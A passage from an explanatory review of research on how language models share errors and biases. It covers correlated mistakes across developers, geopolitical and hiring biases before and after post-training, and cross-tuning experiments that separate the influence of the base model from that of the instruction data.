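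Models can also fail on the same questions because those questions are hard. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 50 items across three datasets. Independent errors would have produced almost no such items. According to the paper, differences in difficulty alone could produce this clustering.

### Developer, architecture and accuracy

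Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of shared mistakes, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took models' answers to exam questions from two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models. They also had 20 models score how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and compared the scores with human ratings for 450 of the 1,800 pairs.

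On HELM, where every question has four options, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 percent of the time on average. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent expected by chance. After rescaling to account for chance, the two results are fairly close, at 0.40 and 0.34. Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed more often than chance, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM.

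Kim and colleagues then used regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair of models adds to the pair's agreement, holding the other recorded characteristics constant. For the résumés, they measured agreement as the correlation between two models' deviations from the human ratings, and accuracy as the correlation between a model's ratings and the human ratings.

| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
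|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | 349 | 71 | 20 |
| **Same company** | +0.066 | +0.022 | +0.021 (not significant) |
| **Same base architecture** | +0.076 | not included | not included |
| **Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average** | +0.050 | +0.136 | +0.086 |

More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, the predicted agreement between two models from different companies is 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and 52 percent if both are one standard deviation below. Coming from the same company adds only 2 points to the predicted agreement.

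On Hugging Face, by contrast, sharing an architecture or a company each increases agreement more than high accuracy does. Many models on that leaderboard are adapted from other developers' models, so models with the same architecture often share a base model. A large difference in size reduced agreement slightly. HELM includes many commercial models whose size and architecture are secret, so the regression couldn't control for either. Some of the apparent effect of accuracy on HELM may therefore be due to size and architecture.

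These estimates are probably less precise than the published standard errors imply. The 349 Hugging Face models form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so one unusual model affects many data points. Tieman and Markou dealt with the same problem by resampling whole models instead of pairs.

Errors in the answer key may also make accurate models seem to err alike. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has the wrong answer marked as correct on 50 of them, and every model gives the true answer to those 50. Two weak models are both wrong on another 200 questions and, by chance, give the same wrong answer on a third of them. They then share a "wrong" answer on 117 of 250 questions, or 47 percent. Two strong models are both wrong on only 50 other questions and also match on a third of them by chance, so they share a "wrong" answer on 67 of 100. Agreement is 20 points higher for the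 strong models, although they have no more misconceptions in common.

It isn't clear how often this happens. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, the models unanimously contradicted the answer key on 134 of 1,500 questions, which the paper treats only as candidates for review. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a hand check of three suspect questions, which found independent evidence of a wrong label for only one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines six questions that four models all seemed to get wrong in the same way. Two of the answers were correct but in an unexpected format. The other four were real shared mistakes, such as giving an energy per mole when the key had it per gram. Bad keys probably explain some but not all of the link between accuracy and agreement.

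Choosing a model from another family reduces shared error less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to judge whether claims were true. They did this for 15 open-weight models from five families. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of false claims that two probes accept, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

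$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term is the overlap expected if errors were independent, and the second is the excess over that. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The formula shows why the change is so small. If both error rates are 20 percent, the independent overlap is 4 percent, and cutting the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the excess by only 1.6 points.

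### Correlated errors in forecasts

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude correlated at 0.82, and those of the other two pairs at 0.75 and 0.74. Some answers may have leaked into the models' training data, so Spiro removed 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with extreme confidence. The average correlation barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.78.

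Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise". That is too strong, because zero isn't the chance level here. Both errors contain the same outcome, which makes them correlate even when the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters write down unrelated random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.25. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts a variance of 0.0625, so the correlation between the errors is

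$$\frac{\text{Var(outcome)}}{\text{Var(outcome)} + \text{Var(forecast)}} = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.0625} = 0.80$$

Two forecasters who know nothing and share nothing would therefore get a result in the range that Spiro reports.

The real models' forecasts were informative, which lowers the correlation expected by chance. Suppose each forecaster's probabilities average 65 percent on questions that resolve yes and 35 percent on the rest, with the same random scatter as before. Their mean squared error is then 0.185, close to GPT-4o's 0.183 and Gemini's 0.182, and their errors have a correlation of 0.66. A correlation of 0.77 still suggests some sharing, but much less than if the chance level were zero. A fairer test would correlate the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and questions that resolved no.

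All three models also overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. This could be a shared bias, or it could come from caution, since any forecaster who hedges towards 50 percent will overestimate yes if most questions resolve no. The résumé results of Kim and colleagues have a milder version of the common-outcome problem, because an unusual human rating shifts every model's error in the same direction.

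### When models agree by declining to answer

Some tests measure social bias directly. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) compared 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families on over a million prompts. In an example from slides by Jeong and colleagues, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book an Uber, and the model is asked who was uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't say, so the fair answer is "can't be determined". A second set of questions asks the model to choose between two people, such as an African man and a Jewish man, with no option to abstain.

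The post-trained models often abstained when they could, which made them look neutral. Stereotyped preferences reappeared when the models had to choose, especially in smaller models. GPT-4o mini, for example, often abstained on the questions about gender but tended to pick the female option when forced to choose. Abstention also inflates measured agreement. Two models that each answer "unknown" 95 percent of the time will agree on at least 90 percent of the questions, even if their underlying preferences are opposite.

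Post-training still affected model families differently. It made Gemma models switch to "unknown" especially often, while early Llama models changed less. Its effect on bias varied even between closely related models. On the ambiguous questions, it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's bias score from 18.6 to 1.4 but raised Llama 3.2 3B's from 12.0 to 15.7, on a scale from −100 to 100 where positive scores are stereotypical.

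An earlier version with 24 models, *Bias Similarity Across Large Language Models* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2024), reports that post-trained models resembled each other more than their own base models. On forced-choice questions about religion, the post-trained Gemma 2 9B was at a distance of 0.91 from its base model, where 0 means the two models gave their answers in the same proportions. The post-trained Llama 3 70B was less than 0.01 from several post-trained Gemma models. These results suggest that post-training makes families alike, but part of the similarity may be shared refusal, because some models refused to answer even the forced-choice questions. Jeong and colleagues avoid causal claims about differences between developers because data, architecture and training all differ.

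### Newer models are more alike but still distinguishable

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (August 2026), Qiao, Ding and Fan gave 10,000 benchmark prompts to 32 models from six families. They used another model to convert each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured the average distance between two models' responses to the same prompt. Newer models were closer to models from other families, with a correlation of −0.52 between release date and distance. The trend was almost the same with three other conversion models.

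This doesn't show that newer models share more biases. Most of the prompts have correct answers, and Qiao and colleagues didn't control for accuracy. If two models with unrelated errors both improve from 60 to 90 percent accuracy, the share of questions that both get right rises from 36 to 81 percent, so higher accuracy alone makes their responses more similar. The trend also includes GPT-2, a 2019 model that was very different from all the others and is the oldest by more than three years. Kim and colleagues' results are better evidence of convergence because they exclude questions that either model got right.

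Model families were still easy to recognise in the same data. For 21 of the 32 models, the nearest neighbour came from the same family, compared with about five expected if neighbours were random.

The differences are clearer when the prompt has almost no content. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think about?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) had 16 open-weight models continue openings such as "Actually,". OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming 27 percent of the time and mathematics 25 percent. Llama's most frequent topic was literature, at 9 percent. DeepSeek's models produced religious text in 4.6 percent of their outputs, compared with less than 0.05 percent for GPT-OSS. Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions. Even so, programming and mathematics were among the top five topics in every family.

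Kwon and Zou had left out the chat template, the standard markers that show a model where the user's message begins and ends. With the template in place, models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. Two families can therefore look alike in ordinary conversation but have quite different tendencies, which an auditor who tests only one format could easily miss.

Models that write less alike also tend to share fewer mistakes. Tieman and Markou measured how similarly two models write by how well their answers to open-ended chat prompts compress together, after adjusting for length and the mix of characters. The correlation between differences in writing and shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks was modest, averaging −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was negative on all ten.

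### From shared mistakes to shared influences

Shared mistakes on factual questions are only indirect evidence about hidden influences on decisions. Those mistakes can come from missing knowledge, whereas a hidden influence is a response to a change in one feature of the input, such as an applicant's name. Two models could respond to the name in the same way or in opposite ways, whether or not they share most of their factual mistakes.

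The résumé scores in Kim and colleagues' study are closer to the decisions that matter. They simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of those applicants were probably a poor fit for the job, and the researchers didn't vary names or other features, so the result shows that models agree about applicants but not why. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) addresses correlated biases in hiring directly and argues that they lead to unequal rates of exclusion.

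To test for a shared hidden influence, an auditor could adapt the method to paired résumés. Suppose two models each give the result in the earlier worked example, with 120 flips in 1,336 pairs, 80 of them towards the woman. By chance, about 11 pairs would flip in both models (120 × 120/1,336). A much larger overlap, say 40, might only mean that the same applicants are borderline for both models, so the auditor should also check whether the shared flips go in the same direction. Two-thirds of each model's flips are towards the woman, so the directions would match by chance 56 percent of the time, since (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9. A higher rate would suggest that gender affects the two models' judgements of particular résumés in similar ways, beyond the average lean towards women already visible in their effect sizes.

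### Rival explanations of agreement

Agreement beyond chance can have several causes, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| **Overlapping web text** | Base models agree before any post-training, and agree more when their corpora overlap more. Their mistakes resemble common human ones. |
| **Similar post-training aims** | Agreement grows during post-training, mainly on matters that developers deliberately train, such as discrimination. |
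| **Training on one another's outputs** | A student resembles its teacher more than it resembles other models, even in arbitrary quirks. |
| **Flawed or leaked test items** | Agreement is concentrated in particular items and falls on new or corrected ones. |
| **Convergence on correct answers** | Agreement rises with accuracy but disappears among questions that both models get wrong. |

A correlation can't choose among these explanations because it measures only how much two models have in common. Suppose model A's score on each item is $c + u_A$ and model B's is $c + u_B$, where $c$ is whatever they share and the $u$ terms are unrelated and equally variable. The correlation is then

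$$\frac{\text{Var}(c)}{\text{Var}(c) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

If $c$ is the sum of unrelated contributions from web text and post-training, it affects the correlation only through their combined variance. A correlation of 0.5 could arise whether web text supplied all of $c$, post-training did, or each supplied half.

Regression helps separate the causes of agreement only when they vary independently, and they tend to change together. Newer models are usually more accurate, and their developers have had more opportunity to train them on other models' outputs. The explanations also overlap, because a web page containing text from ChatGPT is both part of the common web text and a way for one model's output to reach another.

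Some evidence suggests that models agree partly because they learned from similar text and went through similar post-training. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 facts about the world's writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172. Errors or gaps in web text that all four learned from could explain this, but so could mistakes in the reference data. Spiro found that the models' average bias across five categories of question closely matched that of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, with a correlation of 0.87. This fits with models learning the bias from human writing, but five categories are very few, and the match disappeared in later questions. The clearest sign of post-training's influence is that the models share a habit of abstaining, while base models abstain much less.

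Models from different developers may also have undisclosed connections. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related. A common base model or training on the same outputs would explain this more naturally than two companies independently making the same mistakes.

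When models make decisions about people, convergence on correct answers can't easily explain a shared preference for certain names, because the applicant's qualifications are the same in both versions. Flawed test items can still make models agree if the paired versions differ in more than the trait being tested. The Spanish résumés, for example, also added work experience. Every model may reasonably prefer the added experience, and the auditor will then mistake that for a shared response to language. Rewriting the pairs in several independent ways would help rule this out.

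That leaves web text, post-training and other models' outputs. One earlier study cited in *Monocultural Biases* found that pretraining data matters most for bias, but another found that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes models' outputs more alike. Both could be right, because pretraining might produce most of a preference while post-training makes different models express it in the same way.

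## Comparing a base model with its post-trained version

The easiest way to find out where an influence arose is to run the same test on a model before and after post-training. Developers of open-weight models often release both versions, so the auditor doesn't have to train anything. If the base model already shows the influence, pretraining probably produced it. If only the post-trained version shows it, post-training seems to be responsible. Repeating the comparison across developers shows whether their post-training has similar effects. However, base models don't follow instructions, so a test that works well on one version may barely work on the other.

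### Measuring a model that doesn't follow instructions

Auditors get a usable answer from a base model by ending the prompt just before the answer letter and reading the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as the next token. The log-odds of this forced choice are $\ln\big(P(A)/P(B)\big)$. A value of 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

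The auditor asks each question twice, with the options swapped, because a model may prefer a particular letter. Suppose a model assigns 80 percent probability to A and 18 percent to B when China is option A, and 60 percent to A and 38 percent to B when China is option B. The log-odds for China are ln(80/18) = 1.49 in the first case and ln(38/60) = −0.46 in the second. Averaging them cancels out the preference for the letter A and gives 0.52, or odds of 1.7 to 1 in favour of China. The model's most likely answer is "A" both times, so an auditor who looked only at its top answers would see no preference for China.

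Swapping the order of the options can't reveal a preference that the question fails to elicit. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey. The models leaned towards whichever option was labelled A. Once they averaged over the possible option orders, the base models' answers were close to uniformly random, even though the great majority of people give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether the person has given birth in the past year. A base model that scores zero may therefore have no preference, or it may not be responding to the content of the question.

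The format of the prompt matters too. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B could give opposite answers to two paraphrases of one statement about state security. Without instruction tuning, the model's most likely next word was neither "yes" nor "no". They addressed this by showing the model 60 survey questions with a Swiss member of parliament's answers, then asking it to predict that person's answer to one more. They repeated this for up to 192 members and compared the average prediction with the real answers.

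This method gave usable scores for the Llama base models, and some of those scores changed direction after tuning. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement that a parent should stay at home full-time by 21 points, and the tuned version underestimated it by 26.5. But OLMo's base model still answered "no" every time. The method also measures how well a model predicts politicians' views, and those predictions may differ from what the model would decide itself.

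An auditor can avoid answer letters by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two complete sentences, as Yahia and colleagues did with stereotypes. They chose this method partly because early versions of their models often failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, even after five worked examples. It allows a fairer comparison between a base model and its post-trained version.

### Geopolitical preferences before and after post-training

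Bladon and Bent used forced choices to compare seven base models with their post-trained versions, all with between 7 and 9 billion parameters. Mistral comes from France, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 from the United States, and Qwen 2.5, Baichuan 2, Yi 1.5 and GLM 4 from China. The test covered 28 pairs of countries and 79 made-up disputes. In one, a military aircraft enters a neighbour's airspace, and the neighbour shoots it down and says the incursion was deliberate. The researchers swapped which country was the aggressor and ran the test in English, French and Chinese.

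They also asked each question in two opposite forms: which country acted more justifiably, and which acted less justifiably. A model that favours China should answer China to the first and the other country to the second. The main results use the 31 disputes where the answer switched in this way in at least 70 percent of model-language combinations. Lowering the threshold to 50 percent kept 75 of the 79 disputes and did not change the directions of the effects.

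These are the log-odds in favour of China for the four Chinese developers' models, in English, with each figure rounded separately:

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba)** | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| **GLM 4 (Zhipu)** | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| **Baichuan 2 (Baichuan)** | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| **Yi 1.5 (01.AI)** | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models all moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven families therefore shifted toward their developer's home region, with Yi as the exception.

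Qwen's change is by far the largest. Its base model has almost even odds in favour of China, at $e^{-0.15} = 0.86$ to 1, and its chat model has odds of $e^{2.91} = 18.4$ to 1. The odds therefore increase by a factor of $e^{3.06}$, or about 21. Bladon and Bent call this an 18-fold shift, but 18 is roughly the chat model's odds, not the change from the base model.

When the researchers let Qwen's chat model write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, its log-odds for China fell to +0.84, or 2.3 to 1. Its actual choices split almost evenly because it tended to choose option B whichever country that was, so the earlier odds don't mean that the model sides with China 18 times out of 19 in practice. Log-odds can detect a leaning that rarely changes a decision, so they aren't interchangeable with the hiring audits' effect sizes, which are measured in acceptance rates.

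Still, the preference persisted through several checks. An instruction to answer as neutrally as possible left 44 to 64 percent of it in place, depending on the form of the question. The chat models' prompts had included a sentence acknowledging valid perspectives on both sides, but using the same wording for both versions of Qwen made little difference. Among invented countries, Qwen rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest, so the preference doesn't depend on knowledge of real governments.

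The count of six out of seven is much weaker evidence. Only Qwen ended up clearly favouring China. GLM counts as a shift towards China because it moved from disfavouring China to near neutral. Its base model also behaved so unlike the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it may have been trained on some instruction data. Western models count if they moved against China, even if they didn't favour their own country, and Mistral disfavoured France in English. The two versions of Mistral also put very little probability on A or B in English, 0.04 percent for the base and 9 percent for the chat model. Leaving Mistral out gives five of six, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22 percent of the time.

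The result for Yi depended on the scoring method. Yi's chat model tends to begin its answer with a bracket, as in "(A)", so a program that looks for a bare letter captures almost none of its answer. Yi appeared to have moved towards China when scored that way. Adding the bracket to the prompt reversed the direction. Without the correction, all seven families would have matched their developers' regions, which would happen by chance less than 2 percent of the time.

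### Mistral's answers in French

In English, Mistral's chat model scored −1.46 on France, which means odds of about 4 to 1 against. In French it scored +0.45, or about 1.6 to 1 in favour. Bladon and Bent interpret this as the developer's language bringing out a preference for the developer's country, but they note that they had only one French model.

Mistral's change between languages may be an artefact of the measurement. The model put 60 percent of its probability on A or B in French but only 9 percent in English, so the English score reflects a small and perhaps unrepresentative part of what the model might have said. The paper's text describes Mistral's French result as the only positive score for France among the post-trained models, but its table lists positive scores in French for five others, including +0.57 for Gemma. Mistral differs from the others in how much its score changed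 between languages.

Chinese prompts moved five of the seven chat models towards China, with Mistral moving the most (2.64). They also moved all seven base models towards China, and the chat models didn't move significantly further than their base models. The language of a prompt can therefore change a score even without post-training, so an auditor should compare the base and chat versions in the same language.

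### The earlier evidence from cognitive biases

The idea that post-training creates biases goes back to at least 2023, when *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues) tested whether models share three well-known human errors. In the decoy effect, people become more likely to choose an option when a similar but clearly worse one is added. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure gain over a risky one with a higher average value. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is plausible. For example, "all diamonds are gems, some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent" has a true conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises.

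For each bias, the researchers compared how often a model chose a target answer with and without the feature that triggers the error. In the certainty test, a model first chose between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000, and then between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. A model that chose the $3,000 option 30 percent of the time in the first choice and 70 percent in the second would score 0.40. The base models didn't answer reliably, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers, corrected for how likely each answer was after the word "Answer:" alone.

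| Bias | GPT-3, base → tuned | T5, base → tuned | Mistral, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Certainty** | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| **Belief, valid arguments** | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| **Belief, invalid arguments** | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| **Decoy, dearer target** | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| **Decoy, cheaper target** | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

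The tuned models were more biased in nearly every row, which suggested that tuning had introduced or strengthened the biases, but some of the low base scores have other explanations. In the decoy tests, the GPT-3 base model almost always chose the last option, regardless of what it was. When Itzhak and colleagues first showed Mistral's base model a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned model's score without examples. The base model apparently already had the tendency but showed it only after examples of the format. The other base models' scores stayed low even with examples, so the format doesn't explain every low score. The researchers left open where the biases came from, and the later cross-tuning study from Itzhak's group found that the base model mattered more than the tuning data.

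### Creating a tendency or bringing it out

A before-and-after comparison can go wrong because it measures two things at once: how strong a tendency is, and how much the model responds to the task at all. As a rough approximation, let the measured effect be $m = r\,t$, where $t$ is the tendency and $r$ is the model's responsiveness. Then

$$\frac{m_{\text{after}}}{m_{\text{before}}} = \frac{r_{\text{after}}}{r_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{t_{\text{after}}}{t_{\text{before}}}$$

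Post-training brings out an existing tendency if it raises $r$ and leaves $t$ unchanged, and creates a new one if it changes $t$ from zero to a nonzero value. To tell these apart, the auditor needs a control, such as an applicant's qualifications, whose effect should also grow if the model has only become more responsive.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) asked models to choose between two applicants for jobs in 177 occupations, 70,800 times per model. The résumés stated gender, race and disability openly, so the study measured their influence but not whether the models hid it. In ten matched pairs, the advantage for women was 396 percent larger in the post-trained models than in the base models, the advantage for Black applicants was 413 percent larger, and the penalty for disability was 152 percent larger. Wang and colleagues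 conclude that post-training amplifies the role of demographics.

However, the base models barely responded to qualifications either. This table gives the effect of each feature on the log-odds of choosing an applicant, calculated from the published estimates for the matched pairs:

| Feature | Base | Post-trained | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Woman** | 0.026 | 0.126 | 5.0× |
| **Black** | 0.019 | 0.096 | 5.1× |
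| **Disabled** | −0.035 | −0.087 | 2.5× |
| **One more year of education** | 0.021 | 0.097 | 4.5× |
| **One more year of experience** | 0.094 | 0.399 | 4.3× |
| **Grades one standard deviation higher** | 0.142 | 0.496 | 3.5× |

Being a woman helped an applicant about as much as 1.2 more years of education in the base models and 1.3 more years in the post-trained ones. The base estimate for gender has a standard error of about 17 percent, so that difference could easily be noise. Relative to education, the disability penalty shrank from the equivalent of 1.6 years before post-training to 0.9 years afterwards. Most of the growth therefore looks like a general increase in responsiveness. This assumes that post-training didn't change how much qualifications affect the models' decisions, which it may well have done. The absolute effect, which is what matters for applicants, did grow.

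The same reasoning leads to a different conclusion about Qwen's preference for China. The 95 percent confidence interval for the base model runs from −0.34 to +0.04. Even at the top of that range, post-training would have had to multiply the preference more than 70 times, compared with 3 to 5 times for qualifications in the hiring test. Post-training therefore more likely created the preference, unless the base model has one that this kind of question doesn't reveal. Bladon and Bent say they can't rule that out in general. A useful control would be to test the base model on disputes in which one side is obviously at fault. If it picks the right side in those, its neutrality about China is much stronger evidence that it lacks the preference. Evidence from inside the model could also help, such as the pro-China feature that researchers have found in Qwen.

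*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) reports that base models' total political bias is around zero and that instruction tuning moves models to the left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found a correlation of 0.88 between the stances in training data and those of models across eight policy issues, and most of the base models already showed it. Both results can be true, because opinions on different issues can cancel out in a total. A correlation also doesn't depend on the size of the stances, so a base model with faint opinions in the same pattern as the training data would correlate just as well as a model with strong ones. With only eight issues, though, the correlation is uncertain.

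Post-training can also bring out some preferences and create others in the same model. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) asked Olmo 3 7B for "random" choices at four stages of training. They counted a bias when the model gave the same answer in more than 65 percent of its replies. They then asked the question in 30 everyday settings to see whether the answer persisted. When asked for a random popular butterfly, the base model usually chose the monarch. The instruction-tuned model did too, even when asked which butterfly to put on a birthday invitation. When asked for a random number, the base model always said 1. The instruction-tuned model usually said 42, but that answer mostly disappeared when the question was about a raffle ticket.

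Biases that persisted after rewording rose only from 9.8 percent of questions in the base model to 12.6 percent after all post-training. Those that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent, with most of the increase at instruction tuning. This suggests an auditor should reword the test before deciding where an influence came from. But the researchers derived all their questions from the instruction-tuning data, which probably makes that stage look more important than it would on other questions. They also had to give the base model a different prompt format.

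The stereotypes that Yahia and colleagues measured from sentence probabilities fit the more stable pattern. In a small OLMo 2 model, they rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining and changed little during post-training. The direction of the post-training change varied by model, with the preference for stereotypes about professions growing by 14 percent in OLMo 2 and 10 percent in Qwen 2.5 but falling by 9 percent in Llama 3.2.

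Post-training can also hide a tendency. Suppose a base model gives the stereotyped answer to 60 percent of questions and the opposite answer to 40 percent, a gap of 20 points. After post-training, it answers "can't tell" 95 percent of the time and splits the remaining 5 percent as before. The gap is now 1 point, but the log-odds between the two answers are still ln(60/40) = 0.41. Jeong and colleagues found that post-trained models tend to abstain, which could produce this pattern.

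A tendency may also remain where post-training didn't teach the model to be careful. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which models showed little prejudice when the text mentioned race explicitly, but substantial prejudice when African American English was the only clue. The prejudice was especially strong in models fine-tuned with human feedback. An auditor who tests only explicit mentions would conclude that post-training had removed the bias. Since hidden influences usually involve indirect clues such as names, auditors should test both the base model and the post-trained version with those clues.

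### From the stage to the cause

If the measurement works equally well on both versions, comparing them shows at which stage a behaviour appears. It doesn't show which data caused the behaviour, because post-training includes several steps and a great many examples. Alibaba may have deliberately trained Qwen to favour China, or the preference may be a side effect of training it to be helpful or to refuse certain requests. Intermediate versions like Olmo's can narrow the search to one step, but an association between the training data and the behaviour doesn't prove that the data caused it. Wang and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's safety training data contains fewer conversations advocating equality for disabled people than for women or racial minorities. This could explain why disabled applicants fare worse, but the comparison covers only three groups.

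The comparison also doesn't show that the same post-training would have the same effect on another base. In the earlier invented example, recipe 2 lowered the influence from 5 points to 4 in base A but raised it from 1 to 2 in base B, so an auditor who tested the recipe on only one base would misjudge its effect on the other. Alibaba's post-training might likewise have produced a much smaller or a larger preference for China in Llama.

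## Training different base models on the same data

To find out whether Alibaba's post-training would have given Llama a preference for China too, someone would have to use a factorial design, training the Qwen and Llama bases separately with each developer's recipe. Because each base is paired with each recipe, an auditor can separate the effect of the base from the effect of the recipe. The design also avoids the main problem with before-and-after comparisons, which is that a model barely responds to the test before post-training. Every model in a factorial design has had post-training and follows instructions.

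The purest experiment would pretrain one architecture on two different corpora, but few researchers can afford that. They can instead use cross-tuning, which costs less because it starts from existing base models and only swaps their instruction data.

### Cross-tuning OLMo and T5

Itzhak and colleagues cross-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The Allen Institute for AI had tuned its OLMo model on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and an assistant. Google had tuned its T5 model on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. These two tuned models had opposite biases. For belief bias on valid arguments, T5 scored 0.50, the same direction as human bias, and OLMo scored −0.32. The models differed in both base model and instruction data, so either could explain the difference.

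The researchers trained each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds and measured 32 cognitive biases in each of the 12 models. Thirty of the tests put the model in a manager's position. In the anchoring test, the model decides what share of its testing equipment to give to a new procedure. One version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 percent. If a model chose 40 percent without this added question and 60 percent with it, its score would be (60 − 40)/60 = 0.33. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the model moved in the opposite direction from people. The set-up resembles the paired résumés, with the number 74 in place of the applicant's name. However, the researchers scored only the answers, so they didn't test whether the influence was hidden.

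A model's 32 scores form its bias vector, $\mathbf{v} = (v_1, \dots, v_{32})$, and the distance between two vectors measures how differently two models are biased. The researchers then checked whether models with the same base were closer together than models with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance $a$ to the rest of its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other group:

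$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The score is averaged over all the models. It is near 0 if the grouping means nothing and 1 if the groups are perfectly tight and separate.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| **Instruction data** | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| **Random labels** | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

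Grouping by base model gave a higher score than at least 95 percent of random relabellings, and grouping by instruction data did not. The opposite results on valid arguments also depended on the base model. All six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever data they were trained on.

Other biases behaved differently. These are four of the clearest cases, with each score averaged over three seeds:

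| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framing effect** | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| **Belief bias, valid arguments** | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| **Loss aversion** | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| **Halo effect** | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

The framing effect, in which the wording of the same facts changes a decision, depended on the base model. Loss aversion depended on the training data, and every model trained on Tulu-2 showed more of it than every model trained on Flan. The halo effect, in which one good trait improves the judgement of everything else, depended on the combination of the two. Compared with Flan, Tulu-2 strengthened it in OLMo and weakened it in T5.

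### How much of the difference is noise

A silhouette of 0.104 is low, meaning that models with the same base were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to models with the other base. One reason is that changing only the random seed changed the results a great deal. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 with different seeds scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias, although their accuracy on a general exam differed by only one percentage point.

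Using the two-way equation from the first section, the base accounts for an estimated 12 percent or so of the variation between the published scores of the 12 models, the instruction data for roughly 6 percent, the interaction for 4 percent and the seed for 78 percent. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the primary cause of these biases. The base does account for about twice as much variation as the data, but their conclusion holds only for what remains after averaging out the seed. About 60 percent of the base's share comes from two biases, framing and belief bias. For most of the others, knowing a model's base would be little help in predicting its score.

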